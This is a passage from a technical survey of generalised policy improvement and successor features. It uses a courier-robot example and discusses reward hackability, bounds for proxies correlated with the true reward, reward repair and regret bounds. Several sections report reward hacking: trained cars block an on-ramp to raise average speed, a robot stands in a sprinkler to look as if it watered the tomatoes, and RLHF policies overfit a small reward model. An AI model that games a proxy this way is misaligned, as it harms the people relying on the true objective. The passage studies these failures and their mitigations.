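The proof uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. These are successor features with one feature for each state-action pair, so the return under any reward of this kind is linear in them. If a policy chooses every action with positive probability, slightly changing its probabilities slightly changes its visit counts, and Skalse and colleagues show that these changes can go in every direction the environment's dynamics allow. For each of the two rewards, the visit counts that give the same return as this policy form a flat surface, because returns are linear. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at this policy's visit counts, leaving a wedge in which one return goes up while the other goes down. Some slightly different policy has its visit counts in that wedge, so the rewards are hackable. For an unhackable pair,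 the surfaces must therefore coincide, and both returns must rise on the same side. Because returns are linear, this result extends from nearby policies to all policies, since any difference between two policies' visit counts can be scaled down until it fits in the small neighbourhood.

Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds even if we consider only policies within some ε of the proxy's optimum, or only policies that are nearly but not quite deterministic. This is because both sets contain small regions in which policies can vary in every direction.

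Skalse and colleagues prove a different result for finite sets of policies. If the policies don't all have the same visit counts, then for any reward there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the first but doesn't rank the policies identically. To find it, they gradually change the first reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Some pair of policies must eventually switch places, and they tie just before they do. The reward at the first new tie has the required properties. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the result applies to them. For the courier, the path can begin by raising the penalty per vase from zero. The ranking first changes at a penalty of 0.78, the edge of the cone, where the GPI route ties with policy 2.

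### All pairs of policies and one particular move

One can defend GPI by pointing out that hackability concerns every pair of policies, while an improvement step makes only one move, from the library to the GPI policy. The difference matters in the courier example if each broken vase cancels only a tenth of the reward for a parcel. The weights (1, 0) and (1, −0.1) are hackable because they rank some policies in opposite orders. Compare policy 1, which takes one parcel from A, with a policy that goes to D and takes the three parcels 46% of the time, otherwise leaving with nothing. The second policy collects 1.006 discounted parcels and breaks 0.335 vases, so it wins by 0.006 under the first weights and loses by about 0.03 under the second. But GPI produces a different policy, which earns 2.187 − 0.073 = 2.114 under the second weights, well above either library policy.

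Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "strict, arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, although behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually harmless. For example, it hardly matters if a dishwashing robot's proxy would give a low reward for solving climate change, because the robot is unlikely to find a solution during training. They suggest measuring hackability by how likely an optimiser is to encounter the misranked policies, or counting only differences in true return above some threshold. They also note that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking.

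For GPI, the cone condition is the better test because it requires one comparison for each library policy instead of one for every possible pair of policies. But the reply doesn't help when the scoring reward lies outside the cone. When a vase is valued at 10 parcels, the improvement step moves between the same two policies that make the rewards hackable. GPI selects that move for its high return under the improvement reward. If the library contains a route that gains parcels at the expense of vases, a reward that ignores vases will favour it.

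### Training on a proxy

Skalse and colleagues review early experiments on reward hacking that bear on whether optimisers find such routes in practice. Researchers wrote proxies by hand for several environments and trained policies on them, and the true return suffered in 5 of 9 settings. In some plots, both returns rose at first, then the true return collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. A proxy can therefore look trustworthy early in training and fail later.

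In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured the damage more precisely in five environments, most of them from those early experiments. They compared each trained policy with a base policy, a reasonable starting point such as a model of ordinary human driving. By their definition, a policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's.

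In the traffic environment, a few self-driving cars merge with human drivers on a highway. The proxy is the average speed, and the true reward is the negative of the total commute time. Cars trained on speed learned to block the on-ramp, so that highway traffic moved freely while other cars waited indefinitely to join. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political consequences of lockdowns. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The last environment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns from a reward model fitted to people's preferences. A small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

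The table gives the median true return over five training runs. "Near base" means training on the proxy with a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, near base | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
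| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made the true return worse than the base policy's in all five environments, by a factor of 25 in traffic. These results don't measure GPI, because the policies went through many rounds of training, whereas GPI takes one step from a fixed library. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose environments in which they expected hacking. The structure of the failure still carries over to GPI. The on-ramp strategy resembles the courier's route through D because ordinary driving almost never includes it and the proxy rewards it highly.

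### Improvement that stays near a base policy

The "near base" column shows an attempt to get some of the improvement without the failure. It uses a different definition of closeness between rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the two rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They reject the requirement that the rewards differ by at most a constant at every step, because in realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. A designer who imagines ordinary driving and chooses speed as a proxy has roughly checked for this correlation.

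The guarantee then depends on how far the new policy moves from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the χ² divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure, μ, and the base policy's, μ₀. A policy's occupancy measure is its visit counts, rescaled to add up to 1. The χ² divergence is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 over the new policy's visits. An action that makes up 10% of the new policy's visits adds 0.9 to χ² if it made up 1% of the base policy's visits, and 9.9 if it made up 0.1%. If the base policy never took it, χ² is infinite.

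Let p be the improvement in proxy return over the base policy and t the improvement in true return. Both are per-step averages, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

t ≥ (1/ρ) · [ p − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ]

for any policy that takes only actions which the base policy sometimes takes in the same states. The reasoning is short. On the base policy's visits, the standardised proxy is ρ times the standardised true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder of size √(1 − ρ²). A new policy can raise its proxy return by raising the true return or by exploiting the remainder. Moving a distance of √χ² can't gain more than √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² from the remainder, so anything beyond that must come from the true reward.

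With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, and a proxy gain of 0.2 guarantees none. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace this with the exact worst case over all rewards that have the given correlation with the proxy:

t ≥ ρp − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − p²)

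With the same numbers, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.125 to 0.14. But each bound is positive exactly when p exceeds √((1 − ρ²) χ²), so the sharper one gives a larger guaranteed gain but doesn't show that any additional policies are safe.

Neither bound covers the courier's GPI policy. If policy 2 is the base policy and starts at A, the weights (1, 0) and (1, −10) give identical rewards at every step, so the correlation, which is computed only from policy 2's behaviour, is 1. But the GPI policy goes from C to D, which policy 2 never does, so χ² is infinite.

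If policy 2 went on from C to D one time in a thousand and took the parcels there, the correlation would still be 0.99. But χ² would be about 154, and the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, converted back to the courier's returns, would allow a loss of up to 10.1, compared with an actual loss of 6.7. The bound is therefore useful as a warning in this case, and much closer to the actual loss than the figure of 200 from the per-step difference, but only because the base policy has broken a few vases.

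The penalty protects the true return by steering training towards different changes, ones that earn more proxy reward for each unit of departure from familiar behaviour. Making the same change smaller doesn't have this effect. Suppose the courier chooses a policy at random at the start of each run, taking the GPI policy with probability 0.1 and policy 2 otherwise. Its loss under (1, −10) shrinks from 6.723 to 0.672, but its gain under (1, 0) shrinks by the same factor. The cone for this comparison stays the same, because ψ^π − ψ₂ is shorter but points in the same direction. In the bounds, p and √χ² also shrink together, so if the bounds can't certify the full change, they can't certify a tenth of it.

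The usual penalty in RLHF keeps a policy close to the base policy in the probabilities of its actions in each state, not in the states it reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general, because a small change of action in one state can make a bad state much more likely later. In the glucose environment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Training with penalties on actions failed to improve on the base policy there and in the pandemic environment. For the chatbots in their RLHF experiment, penalizing differences in actions is equivalent to penalizing differences in the states reached, because each response counts as a single action.

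With the penalty on visits, the policies recovered most of the available improvement in traffic and glucose, but only about 11% of it in the pandemic environment. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise argues that penalties that hold a language model near its starting point keep the reward model accurate but limit what the policy can learn. It proposes steering training towards regions where the proxy is likely to be accurate. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* instead derives a rule for stopping the optimisation early, before further gains on the proxy begin to reduce the true return.

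The results in the table also use information that a designer wouldn't have. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true return. Liu and colleagues call this infeasible in practice and choose their own settings by the worst-case return. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some states and actions that the base policy never reached, where the penalty should have been prohibitive. The method estimates the penalty with a neural network, and too little training had left the estimates too low. Training the network longer substantially reduced these visits.

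Liu and colleagues then kept each policy fixed and changed the reward, as the customer does with the courier. In the traffic and pandemic environments, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several levels of correlation with the proxy and scored every policy on all of them. The policies trained against the worst case had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, and the base policy did worst throughout. This is encouraging for improvement under uncertain rewards, but all the sampled rewards correlate with the proxy on the states and actions the base policy visits. Their worst-case results also leave out runs that reach states and actions it never visits, which would include the run where the courier breaks the vase, though they separately report how often such visits occur.

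### Repairing the proxy

Another response is to let someone who dislikes the new behaviour correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a proxy reward and a reference policy, which plays the same role as the base policy. They train a policy on the proxy and ask whether a run by the trained policy or one by the reference policy is better. They use the answers to learn a correction to add to the proxy, then train again on the corrected reward and repeat.

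Many corrections would fit the same answers. The method chooses one that stays close to zero where the proxy already ranks two runs correctly. Where the proxy ranks them wrongly, the correction lowers the reward of the worse run and leaves the better one unchanged. This suits proxies that are too optimistic, such as the courier's. Its weights of (1, 0) overvalue the step that breaks the vase by 10 and are right about everything else. One comparison with a run by policy 2 would point to this error.

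Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, with three training runs for each. In all four, the repaired reward produced policies with a higher true return than the reference policy, and the method matched or beat every alternative tested, including the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues and learning a reward from scratch. After two rounds of corrections, it beat them all except in traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. But the answers came from a simulation with access to the true reward that made occasional random errors, not from people. In the glucose environment, training on the repaired reward for longer than the method did during the repair eventually made the true return worse again.

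They also prove that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that the answers contain no errors, that they compare every run either policy can produce, and that the corrected reward agrees with all of them. The answers must also depend on how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption for whole runs. Under these conditions the corrected reward and the true reward are unhackable, but only relative to the set containing the trained policy and the reference policy. In the courier example, this establishes the cone condition for one library policy without anyone writing down w′, but someone must look at a run in which the vase breaks.

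## Running the improvement step again for a new reward

Once the customer's objection to broken vases is expressed as a number, the engineer can put it into the weights and run GPI again on the same library of policies.

### From new weights to a new policy

The engineer gets the new weights w′ from the customer or estimates them, then takes the dot product of each stored successor feature vector with w′ and applies GPI to the resulting action values. None of this requires further training, and the dot products for a state don't have to be computed until the robot reaches it.

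With n policies in the library and m actions, each decision takes n × m multiplications of this kind, which means four for the courier. This number grows with the library, so GPI fails the strictest test of zero-shot learning that Di Ventura and colleagues propose. Under that test, the amount of computation needed to produce a policy must not depend on how many behaviours the system has stored.

The table gives the courier's highest action values under two new sets of weights. The weights (1, −10) are for the customer who minds about vases, and (0, 1) are for a customer who wants vases broken and doesn't care about parcels.

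| State | Values under (1, −10) | GPI takes | Values under (0, 1) | GPI takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x: 1; y: 1.62 | y | x: 0; y: 0 | x or y |
| B | p: 0; q: 1.8 | q | p: 0; q: 0.81 | q |
| C | u: 2; v: 0 | u | u: 0; v: 0.9 | v |
| D | e: 0; z: −7 | e | e: 0; z: 1 | z |

Under (1, −10), the robot takes y, q and u and leaves C with two parcels. It earns 1.62, whereas the policy built for (1, 0) loses 5.103. The new policy is again at least as good as both library policies, and here it is optimal. The choice changes at C. Under (1, 0), going on to D was worth 2.7 because policy 1 would collect three parcels there. The broken vase now reduces that value by 9, so GPI selects the exit.

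If the customer doesn't specify weights but the robot observes rewards, the engineer can estimate w′ by least squares, choosing the weights that best reproduce the observed rewards from the observed features. Two steps are enough for the courier. A reward of 1 for leaving A with one parcel gives the weight on parcels, and a reward of −7 for three parcels and a broken vase then gives the weight on vases.

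But the estimate depends on where the data come from. If the engineer collects them by running the two library policies from A, no vase ever breaks, so every weight on vases fits the data equally well. A common way to choose among equally good fits is to take the shortest weight vector, which sets the weight on vases to 0. The fit is perfect, but GPI sends the robot through D, breaking the vase. The −7 that would have prevented this enters the data only after the vase breaks.

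Barreto and colleagues count errors in the estimated weights as part of ε, the largest error in the action values. The per-step bound from the previous section is tighter. If the features have length at most 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the weights changes the reward by at most 0.01 per step, so the improved policy's value is at most 0.2 below that of any library policy.

### What the library cannot show

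With weights (0, 1), all the action values in A are 0, because neither policy breaks a vase from A or after moving to B. If the robot breaks the tie by choosing x, it exits at once and earns 0. The route through B, C and D would have earned 0.9³ = 0.729. The improvement theorem still holds, because both library policies also earn 0.

The library contains every part of the better route, and GPI makes the right choice in B, C and D. It can miss the route in A because it values each action as if the robot would follow a single library policy from then on, and reaching the vase takes moves from both policies. Under (1, 0), the parcels in C were a reason to enter B, but they no longer are when parcels have no weight.

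The failure in this example depends on a tie, and it disappears if the weight on parcels changes slightly. A weight of 0.01 makes y worth 0.0162 and x worth 0.01. At a weight of −0.01, y is also worth more, because under policy 1 the robot would then leave B with nothing. With a smaller library, the failure can occur without a tie. If only policy 1 is available and the weights are (0.01, 1), x is worth 0.01 and y is worth 0, so the robot exits with 0.01, although about 0.75 was available.

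Looking one step ahead, as in h-GPI, would solve the problem, because q is worth 0.81 in B. Adding the policy that GPI built earlier for (1, 0) would also solve it, because that policy's successor features from A include the vase. But as Alver and Precup point out, the improvement theorem doesn't show which policies to learn.

### Distance to the nearest solved task

To bound the regret itself, one has to know something about how good the library policies are. Barreto and colleagues assume that each policy πⱼ is optimal for known weights wⱼ, and prove that the regret for new weights w′ is at most

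2/(1 − γ) · [ φ_max · minⱼ ‖w′ − wⱼ‖ + ε ]

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector at any step. The first term measures how far the new task is from the nearest task the library solves. The second is the usual penalty for errors in the action values.

The proof starts from the nearest library policy, πⱼ. By the improvement theorem, GPI does at least as well as πⱼ under the new reward, up to the penalty for ε, so it remains to bound the regret of πⱼ. Let δ be the largest difference per step between the new reward and the one that πⱼ solves. Since πⱼ is optimal for its own reward, switching between the two rewards, as in the previous section, shows that its regret under the new one is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The difference at each step is φ · (w′ − wⱼ), so δ can't exceed φ_max times the distance between the weights.

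The argument needs only one library policy that is optimal for weights near w′. The others can be arbitrarily bad without weakening the bound, provided that their values are accurate. This matters for the courier because policy 1 is optimal in every state only for the weights (0, 0). Policy 2 is optimal in every state for (1, −3) and for any heavier penalty on vases.

Suppose a new customer has weights (1, −2). The distance to (1, −3) is 1, and φ_max is √10 ≈ 3.16, from the step that yields three parcels and a broken vase. The bound is then 20 × 3.16 ≈ 63. But policy 2 is also optimal for every positive multiple of (1, −3), since rescaling a reward doesn't change which policies are best. The multiple nearest to (1, −2) is (0.7, −2.1), at a distance of about 0.32, which lowers the bound to 20. The actual regret is 0, because GPI again takes y, q and u, and no policy earns more than 1.62 from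 A. No run in this environment can collect more than three parcels, so even a bound of 20 is too loose to be useful here.

A large enough library can make the distance small for every reward of interest. Barreto and colleagues propose covering the space of weights with balls, each centred on the weights of one library policy. If γ = 0.9, features have length at most 1 and weight vectors have length 1, returns can reach 10. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, every weight vector must then lie within 0.05 of a solved task. With two features, the weight vectors form a circle, which 63 policies are enough to cover. With three, they form the surface of a sphere, which takes at least 1,600 policies to cover. With four, the minimum is nearly 38,000.

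Few systems could train and store that many policies. When memory is limited, Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a policy only if its weights are far enough from those of every policy in the library. Once the memory is full, they suggest replacing the stored policy whose weights are nearest to the new one's.

### Rewards that no weights reproduce

The bound so far assumes that the features can express the new reward. Barreto and colleagues removed this assumption in 2018. Let r′ be the new reward, r the reward inside the span that stands in for it, and rⱼ the reward that library policy j solves. GPI uses r for the improvement step, and its regret under r′ is at most

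2/(1 − γ) · [ ‖r′ − r‖ + minⱼ ‖r − rⱼ‖ + ε ]

For rewards, ‖·‖ means the largest difference at any step. The first term is the part of the new reward that the features can't express. If r′ lies in the span, the engineer can set r = r′, and this term is zero. The second and third terms are the same as before, except that the distance is now between rewards rather than weights.

That first term brings back the problem of the previous section, because GPI uses r to improve the policy but the result is scored on r′. Suppose the customer with weights (1, −10) also has a delicate floor, and moving from A to B scratches it, which adds a reward of −5. Both features are zero at that step, so any weights predict a reward of 0 there, and the step has no influence on the least-squares fit, which still returns (1, −10). GPI therefore sends the robot into B as before, and it earns 1.62 − 5 = −3.38, while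 policy 1 exits from A and earns 1. The guarantee relative to the library no longer holds, even though the engineer ran GPI again with the best available weights.

Unlike the missing weight on vases, this error shows up in the data, because the fitted reward is wrong by 5 every time the robot moves from A to B. A large error means the features are inadequate for the new reward, at least on the steps in the data. A scratch on a route the robot hasn't taken won't show up in the error.

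The engineer can reduce the misfit by adding features. In the same work, Barreto and colleagues show that rewards can themselves be features. The engineer picks a few example tasks, and the span is then all weighted sums of their rewards. If the example tasks for the courier are (1, 0) and (1, −10), subtracting the second reward from the first and dividing by 10 recovers the count of broken vases, so the example rewards can still represent every reward the original features could. The successor features become ordinary action values, one for each pair of library policy and example task. This helps when people find it easier to say which tasks matter than to list the events that make up a reward.

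### The three sources of regret together

Di Ventura and colleagues state the bound in terms of what a system actually learns. If w′ now stands for the fitted weights and e for the largest error in the library's successor features, the regret is at most

2/(1 − γ) · [ φ_max · minⱼ ‖w′ − wⱼ‖ + ‖r′ − φ · w′‖ + ‖w′‖ · e ]

The terms measure the distance to the nearest library task, the misfit of the linear reward, and the effect of errors in the successor features. Di Ventura and colleagues print the last term without the factor 2/(1 − γ), but a one-state example shows that the factor is needed. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1, action b gives 0, the run never ends, and the library's only policy always takes a. With γ = 0.9, a has a value of 10 and b has a value of 9, because the policy returns to a after one step. If the system estimates both values at 9.5, each estimate is off by only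 0.5, yet GPI may choose b at every step and get a return of 0 instead of 10.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the three terms in the bracket are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The bound is then 20 × 0.35 = 7, of which the distance contributes 2, the misfit 4 and the errors 1. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, returns can't exceed 10, so a policy could earn 3 where 10 was possible and still be within the bound. At γ = 0.99, the same three terms would allow a regret of 70 out of 100. For any discount factor, the bound is at least as large as the entire range of returns once the terms add up to 0.5 or more.

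The three terms have different remedies, some of which conflict. More library policies reduce the first term, and more training data reduces the last. Adding features reduces the misfit, but each feature adds a dimension to the space of weights that the library has to cover.

Di Ventura and colleagues also compare GPI with universal successor features, where one network takes the weights as input and estimates the successor features of the optimal policy for those weights. The first term disappears because there is no nearest library task. But the network has to be accurate for weights it never trained on, which tends to increase the last term.

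### Libraries that cover every weighting

Alver and Precup take the distance bound to imply that, in general, a library guarantees optimal behaviour only if it contains the optimal policy for every possible weight vector. They call this impractical because there are infinitely many weight vectors. In a finite environment, however, many weight vectors share an optimal policy. For example, the courier's best route from A is the same whether the penalty for a vase is 1 parcel or 1,000.

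A convex coverage set contains enough policies that, for every permitted weight vector, at least one of them is optimal. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* proves that GPI over such a set is optimal for every permitted weight vector. This holds because the best policy in the set is already optimal, and GPI can't do worse. The hard part is finding the set without training a policy for every weight vector.

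The algorithm for doing so, SFOLS, requires weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Fixing the sum loses nothing because it only changes the scale, but rescaling can't make a negative weight such as −10 positive. With the courier's original features, the permitted weights describe only customers who are indifferent to broken vases or want them. The route through D is optimal for all of these customers, so it forms a complete coverage set by itself. A customer with weights (1, −10) would get a robot that leaves A with one parcel, because one GPI step from this single policy doesn't find the route worth 1.62. Counting each broken vase as −1 fixes this by changing the customer's weights to (1, 10), or about (0.09, 0.91) after scaling.

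With that change, SFOLS first trains a policy for each extreme:

1. For (1, 0), the best policy from A is the route through D, with successor features (2.187, −0.729).
2. For (0, 1), every policy that spares the vase is optimal, with a value of 0. Suppose that training returns policy 1, with successor features (1, 0).

If the weight on parcels is w and the weight on vases is 1 − w, the route through D is worth 2.187w − 0.729(1 − w) and policy 1 is worth w. These values are equal at w = 0.38. SFOLS trains the next policy at this crossing, called a corner weight. The result is policy 2, which is worth 0.62 at that weight, while the other two are worth 0.38. Policy 2 and the route through D are worth the same at w = 0.5625, where the weight on vases is 0.78 times the weight on parcels. Training there produces no better policy, so the algorithm stops. The library now has an optimal policy from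 A for every permitted weight vector, and policy 1 is redundant.

Checking only the corners is enough, because if none of them leaves room for improvement, no other weight vector does either. Each policy's value is linear in the weights, so the best achievable value, as the maximum of many linear functions, is convex. Between two neighbouring corners, the library's best value is linear, so the gap between it and the best achievable value is also convex. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an end, which here is a corner. With more features, the intervals become regions with flat sides and the same argument applies.

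The optimality guarantee requires that the reward be linear in the features, that the weights lie in the permitted set, and that each round of training find an optimal policy. If training only gets within ε of the optimum, the library is also within ε of the optimum for every permitted weight vector. The guarantee is for the average return over a given distribution of start states, so it doesn't apply if a customer starts the robot somewhere else. The number of rounds grows with the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of corner weights, and coverage sets are often large.

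If the engineer stops early, GPI can partly compensate by switching between policies. The same work bounds the remaining regret by the smaller of two quantities: the largest gap between the optimum and the best single library policy, and Barreto and colleagues' distance bound for the weight vector farthest from any solved task.

### Smaller libraries with other guarantees

Worst Case Policy Iteration, which Zahavy and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a more modest aim. According to *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy*, it finds the weights under which the best library policy earns the least, trains a policy that is optimal for them, and adds it to the library. It repeats these steps until the worst-case value no longer improves. The resulting library is optimal for the worst-case reward but is not guaranteed to be optimal for other rewards.

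The courier example shows how early this training can stop. Suppose the library contains only policy 1, and each broken vase again counts as −1. The library's lowest value is 0, at weights (0, 1), and no policy can do better there because the best possible result is to break no vases. The worst case can't improve, so training ends with policy 1 alone. Under (1, 0), GPI then earns 1 out of a possible 2.187. The worst-case reward is the one under which the library earns the least, but the library may have more to gain under another reward.

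This library would suit someone who needs a minimum return whatever the customer wants. To keep regret low, it makes more sense to train where the gap to the optimum is largest, as SFOLS is designed to do.

Alver and Precup need only as many policies as there are features. They train each policy to collect one feature without triggering the others by giving that feature a positive weight and the rest negative weights. Given new weights, GPI can collect one wanted type of object and then another without picking up unwanted ones. They prove that the result has the highest possible total reward for every weight vector, including those with negative weights.

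The proof relies on strong assumptions. Transitions must be deterministic, because a random slip could trigger the wrong feature. Each feature must be either 0 or one fixed positive number, and the agent must be able to obtain it without the others. The courier's features meet neither condition, because the courier can take one, two or three parcels at a time and can break a vase only while taking three. The total reward is also undiscounted, so a policy that collects everything in ten steps scores the same as one that takes a hundred.

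### How much better could another policy be?

An engineer with a finished library may only want to know whether it is good enough for one customer. The value of the best policy in the library is a lower limit on what GPI will earn. If she also has an upper limit on what any policy could earn, the regret is at most the difference between the two limits.

Such a limit follows from tasks that she has already solved. Suppose the new weights are a sum of solved weights with non-negative coefficients:

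w′ = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …

Then the best achievable value for w′ is at most c₁ times the best value for w₁, plus c₂ times the best value for w₂, and so on. The sum can be higher than the achievable value because each best value may come from a different policy, whereas the robot has to use one policy for all the parts. If several combinations give the same w′, a linear programme can find the one with the lowest limit.

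SFOLS uses this limit to choose which corner to explore first. At the courier's first corner, the weights are 0.38 on parcels and 0.62 on vases, and the best values for the two extremes are 2.187 and 0, so no policy can earn more than 0.38 × 2.187 = 0.83. The library already earned 0.38, so it could improve by at most 0.45, and training improved it by 0.24. An overestimate like this affects the order in which SFOLS visits the corners but not the final library.

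*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* proves that the limit is equivalent to one that Nemecek and Parr introduced in 2021. Their method uses it to decide whether a task needs a new policy or the existing library is good enough. The method trains on randomly sampled tasks rather than choosing which ones to practise.

Requiring non-negative coefficients is a serious restriction, because it usually excludes a customer who dislikes what earlier customers wanted. A negative coefficient turns a high return into a low one, so the limit then depends on the lowest possible return on the solved task rather than the highest. With the lowest and highest possible returns on each solved task, one can bound the value of any linear combination of those tasks. Constrained GPI, the method for limiting overestimates, works with such combinations.

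The customer who wants vases broken is an example. Using the original features again, suppose the engineer has solved (1, 0), with a best value of 2.187 from A, and (1, −3). Then

(0, 1) = ⅓ · (1, 0) − ⅓ · (1, −3)

The first part can contribute at most 2.187/3 = 0.729. Under (1, −3), no step has a negative reward, because even the step that breaks the vase earns 3 − 3 = 0. The return is never below 0, so the second part can contribute at most 0. So no policy can earn more than 0.729, while the best value in the library of policies 1 and 2 is 0. The engineer could take this gap as a warning before the robot exits from A having earned nothing.

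A large gap doesn't by itself prove that a better policy exists, because the upper limit may be too high, although here it is exact. A small gap does show that the regret is small. For the customer with weights (1, −2), parcels can contribute at most 2.187 and vases at most 0, while the library guarantees 1.62. The regret is therefore at most 0.567, far below the bound of 20 based on the distance between the weights.

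Constrained GPI also moves any estimated action value outside its limits back inside them before choosing an action. It can't help the courier with (0, 1), because the library's values in A are already correct and within the limits. To close that gap, the engineer has to plan ahead or add a policy that reaches the vase from A.

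## Measured performance on unseen rewards

Bounds on regret are often too loose to predict an agent's return, so researchers also give trained agents rewards they were not trained on and record the return. The result depends heavily on which rewards the researchers choose and on whether the agent's features can express them.

### The first tests of GPI

When Barreto and colleagues introduced GPI, they tested it on a navigation problem in which an agent has to cross four rooms to reach a goal and can pick up objects of three classes on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the rewards for the three classes changed to new random values between −1 and 1. Over 250 such tasks, GPI's average return was more than twice that of probabilistic policy reuse, another method that draws on old policies. The average return of policy reuse was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning.

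One version of the agent received features that predict the rewards exactly, so every task lay in their span. Other versions learned their features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. These versions also beat both competitors, and they seemed to reach good performance sooner than the version with exact features, possibly because the learned features are active almost everywhere and so give the agent more frequent feedback.

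All versions kept learning during the 20,000 steps of each task and stored the successor features they had learned. The averages therefore mix an agent's first attempts at a new reward with its performance after practice.

The second test separated training from testing more clearly. A simulated robot arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them. While it practised one target, its return also rose on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. Barreto and colleagues measured return on a scale where 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 1 is the score of a deep Q-learning agent that has learned each target separately.

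The features in this test were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so each test reward equaled one of the features. The test rewards were unseen only in the sense that the agent had trained no policy on them. Throughout training, it had been learning how close its four policies would come to the eight test targets.

### Objects seen from the first person

In 2018, Barreto and colleagues used a much harder version of the navigation problem, in which the agent sees a room only through small first-person images and collects televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent first trains on a few base tasks, whose rewards serve as the features. A test task assigns a different reward to each type of object, and the agent estimates the weights by regression on the rewards it observes.

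On a selection of test tasks, GPI produced very good policies almost immediately. The three methods compared with it used the same network architecture but had to learn each new task by a form of Q-learning. One kept the image-processing part of the network unchanged, another could adjust that part, and the third started from scratch. In some tasks, these methods eventually matched or overtook GPI. The results are average rewards per episode over 10 runs, plotted separately for each task.

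GPI also did well when some objects had negative rewards, although the library policies were trained only on base tasks with positive rewards. Their successor features include how much of each object they would collect, so a negative weight on an object steers the agent away from it.

Barreto and colleagues then tested rewards outside the span by replacing the base tasks with a set in which the third and fourth types of object always have the same reward. Suppose a test task values the third type at 1 and the fourth at −1. If the agent meets both equally often, the best fit gives each a weight of 0, and the agent ignores the difference. Performance fell in some tasks, but generally not by much. This may be partly because the first two types still had the right weights. The base tasks also train the library policies, so replacing them changed both the library and the features, and the comparison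 doesn't isolate the effect of either.

The same work explains why a suitable span is not enough. If every base task gives negative rewards for objects, the features can still express positive rewards, but the best policy in each base task is to stand still. A library of these policies gives GPI little useful behavior to choose from when objects have positive rewards.

### One network instead of a library

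Many later experiments use no library of stored policies. Universal successor features, which Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replace the library with a single network, ψ(s, a, w), and the policy takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w) · w. During training, the system draws many weight vectors at random and applies temporal-difference learning to each. For a new reward, it fits a weight vector w and gives it to the network as input, without comparing policies.

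The features φ still have to come from somewhere, and Di Ventura and colleagues identify this as a weakness. If a system learns its features first, by a separate objective, they may be a poor basis for the successor features that it learns afterwards. Forward-backward representations avoid the separate stage. They start from the successor measure m(s, a, s⁺), the expected discounted visits to a later state s⁺, divided by how common that state is in the training data. The system learns two networks, F and B, whose product approximates it:

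m(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)

Here z is a vector that selects one policy from a large family. The value of an action is the average of m(s, a, s⁺) r(s⁺) over the states in the data. Since F doesn't depend on s⁺, it comes out of the average:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of B(s⁺) r(s⁺)

The system gets a policy for the reward r by setting z to z_r and taking the action with the highest value. F serves as the successor features and B as the features, but training fits both together. If the product of F and B matched the successor measures exactly, the policy would be optimal for every bounded reward.

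In practice the vectors have a limited number of components, so different rewards can have the same z. Suppose half of the data comes from a kitchen, where B is (1, 0), and half from a hall, where B is (0, 1). A reward of 1 everywhere in the kitchen and 0 in the hall gives z = (0.5, 0). A reward of 2 in one half of the kitchen and 0 everywhere else gives the same z, so the robot behaves identically for both.

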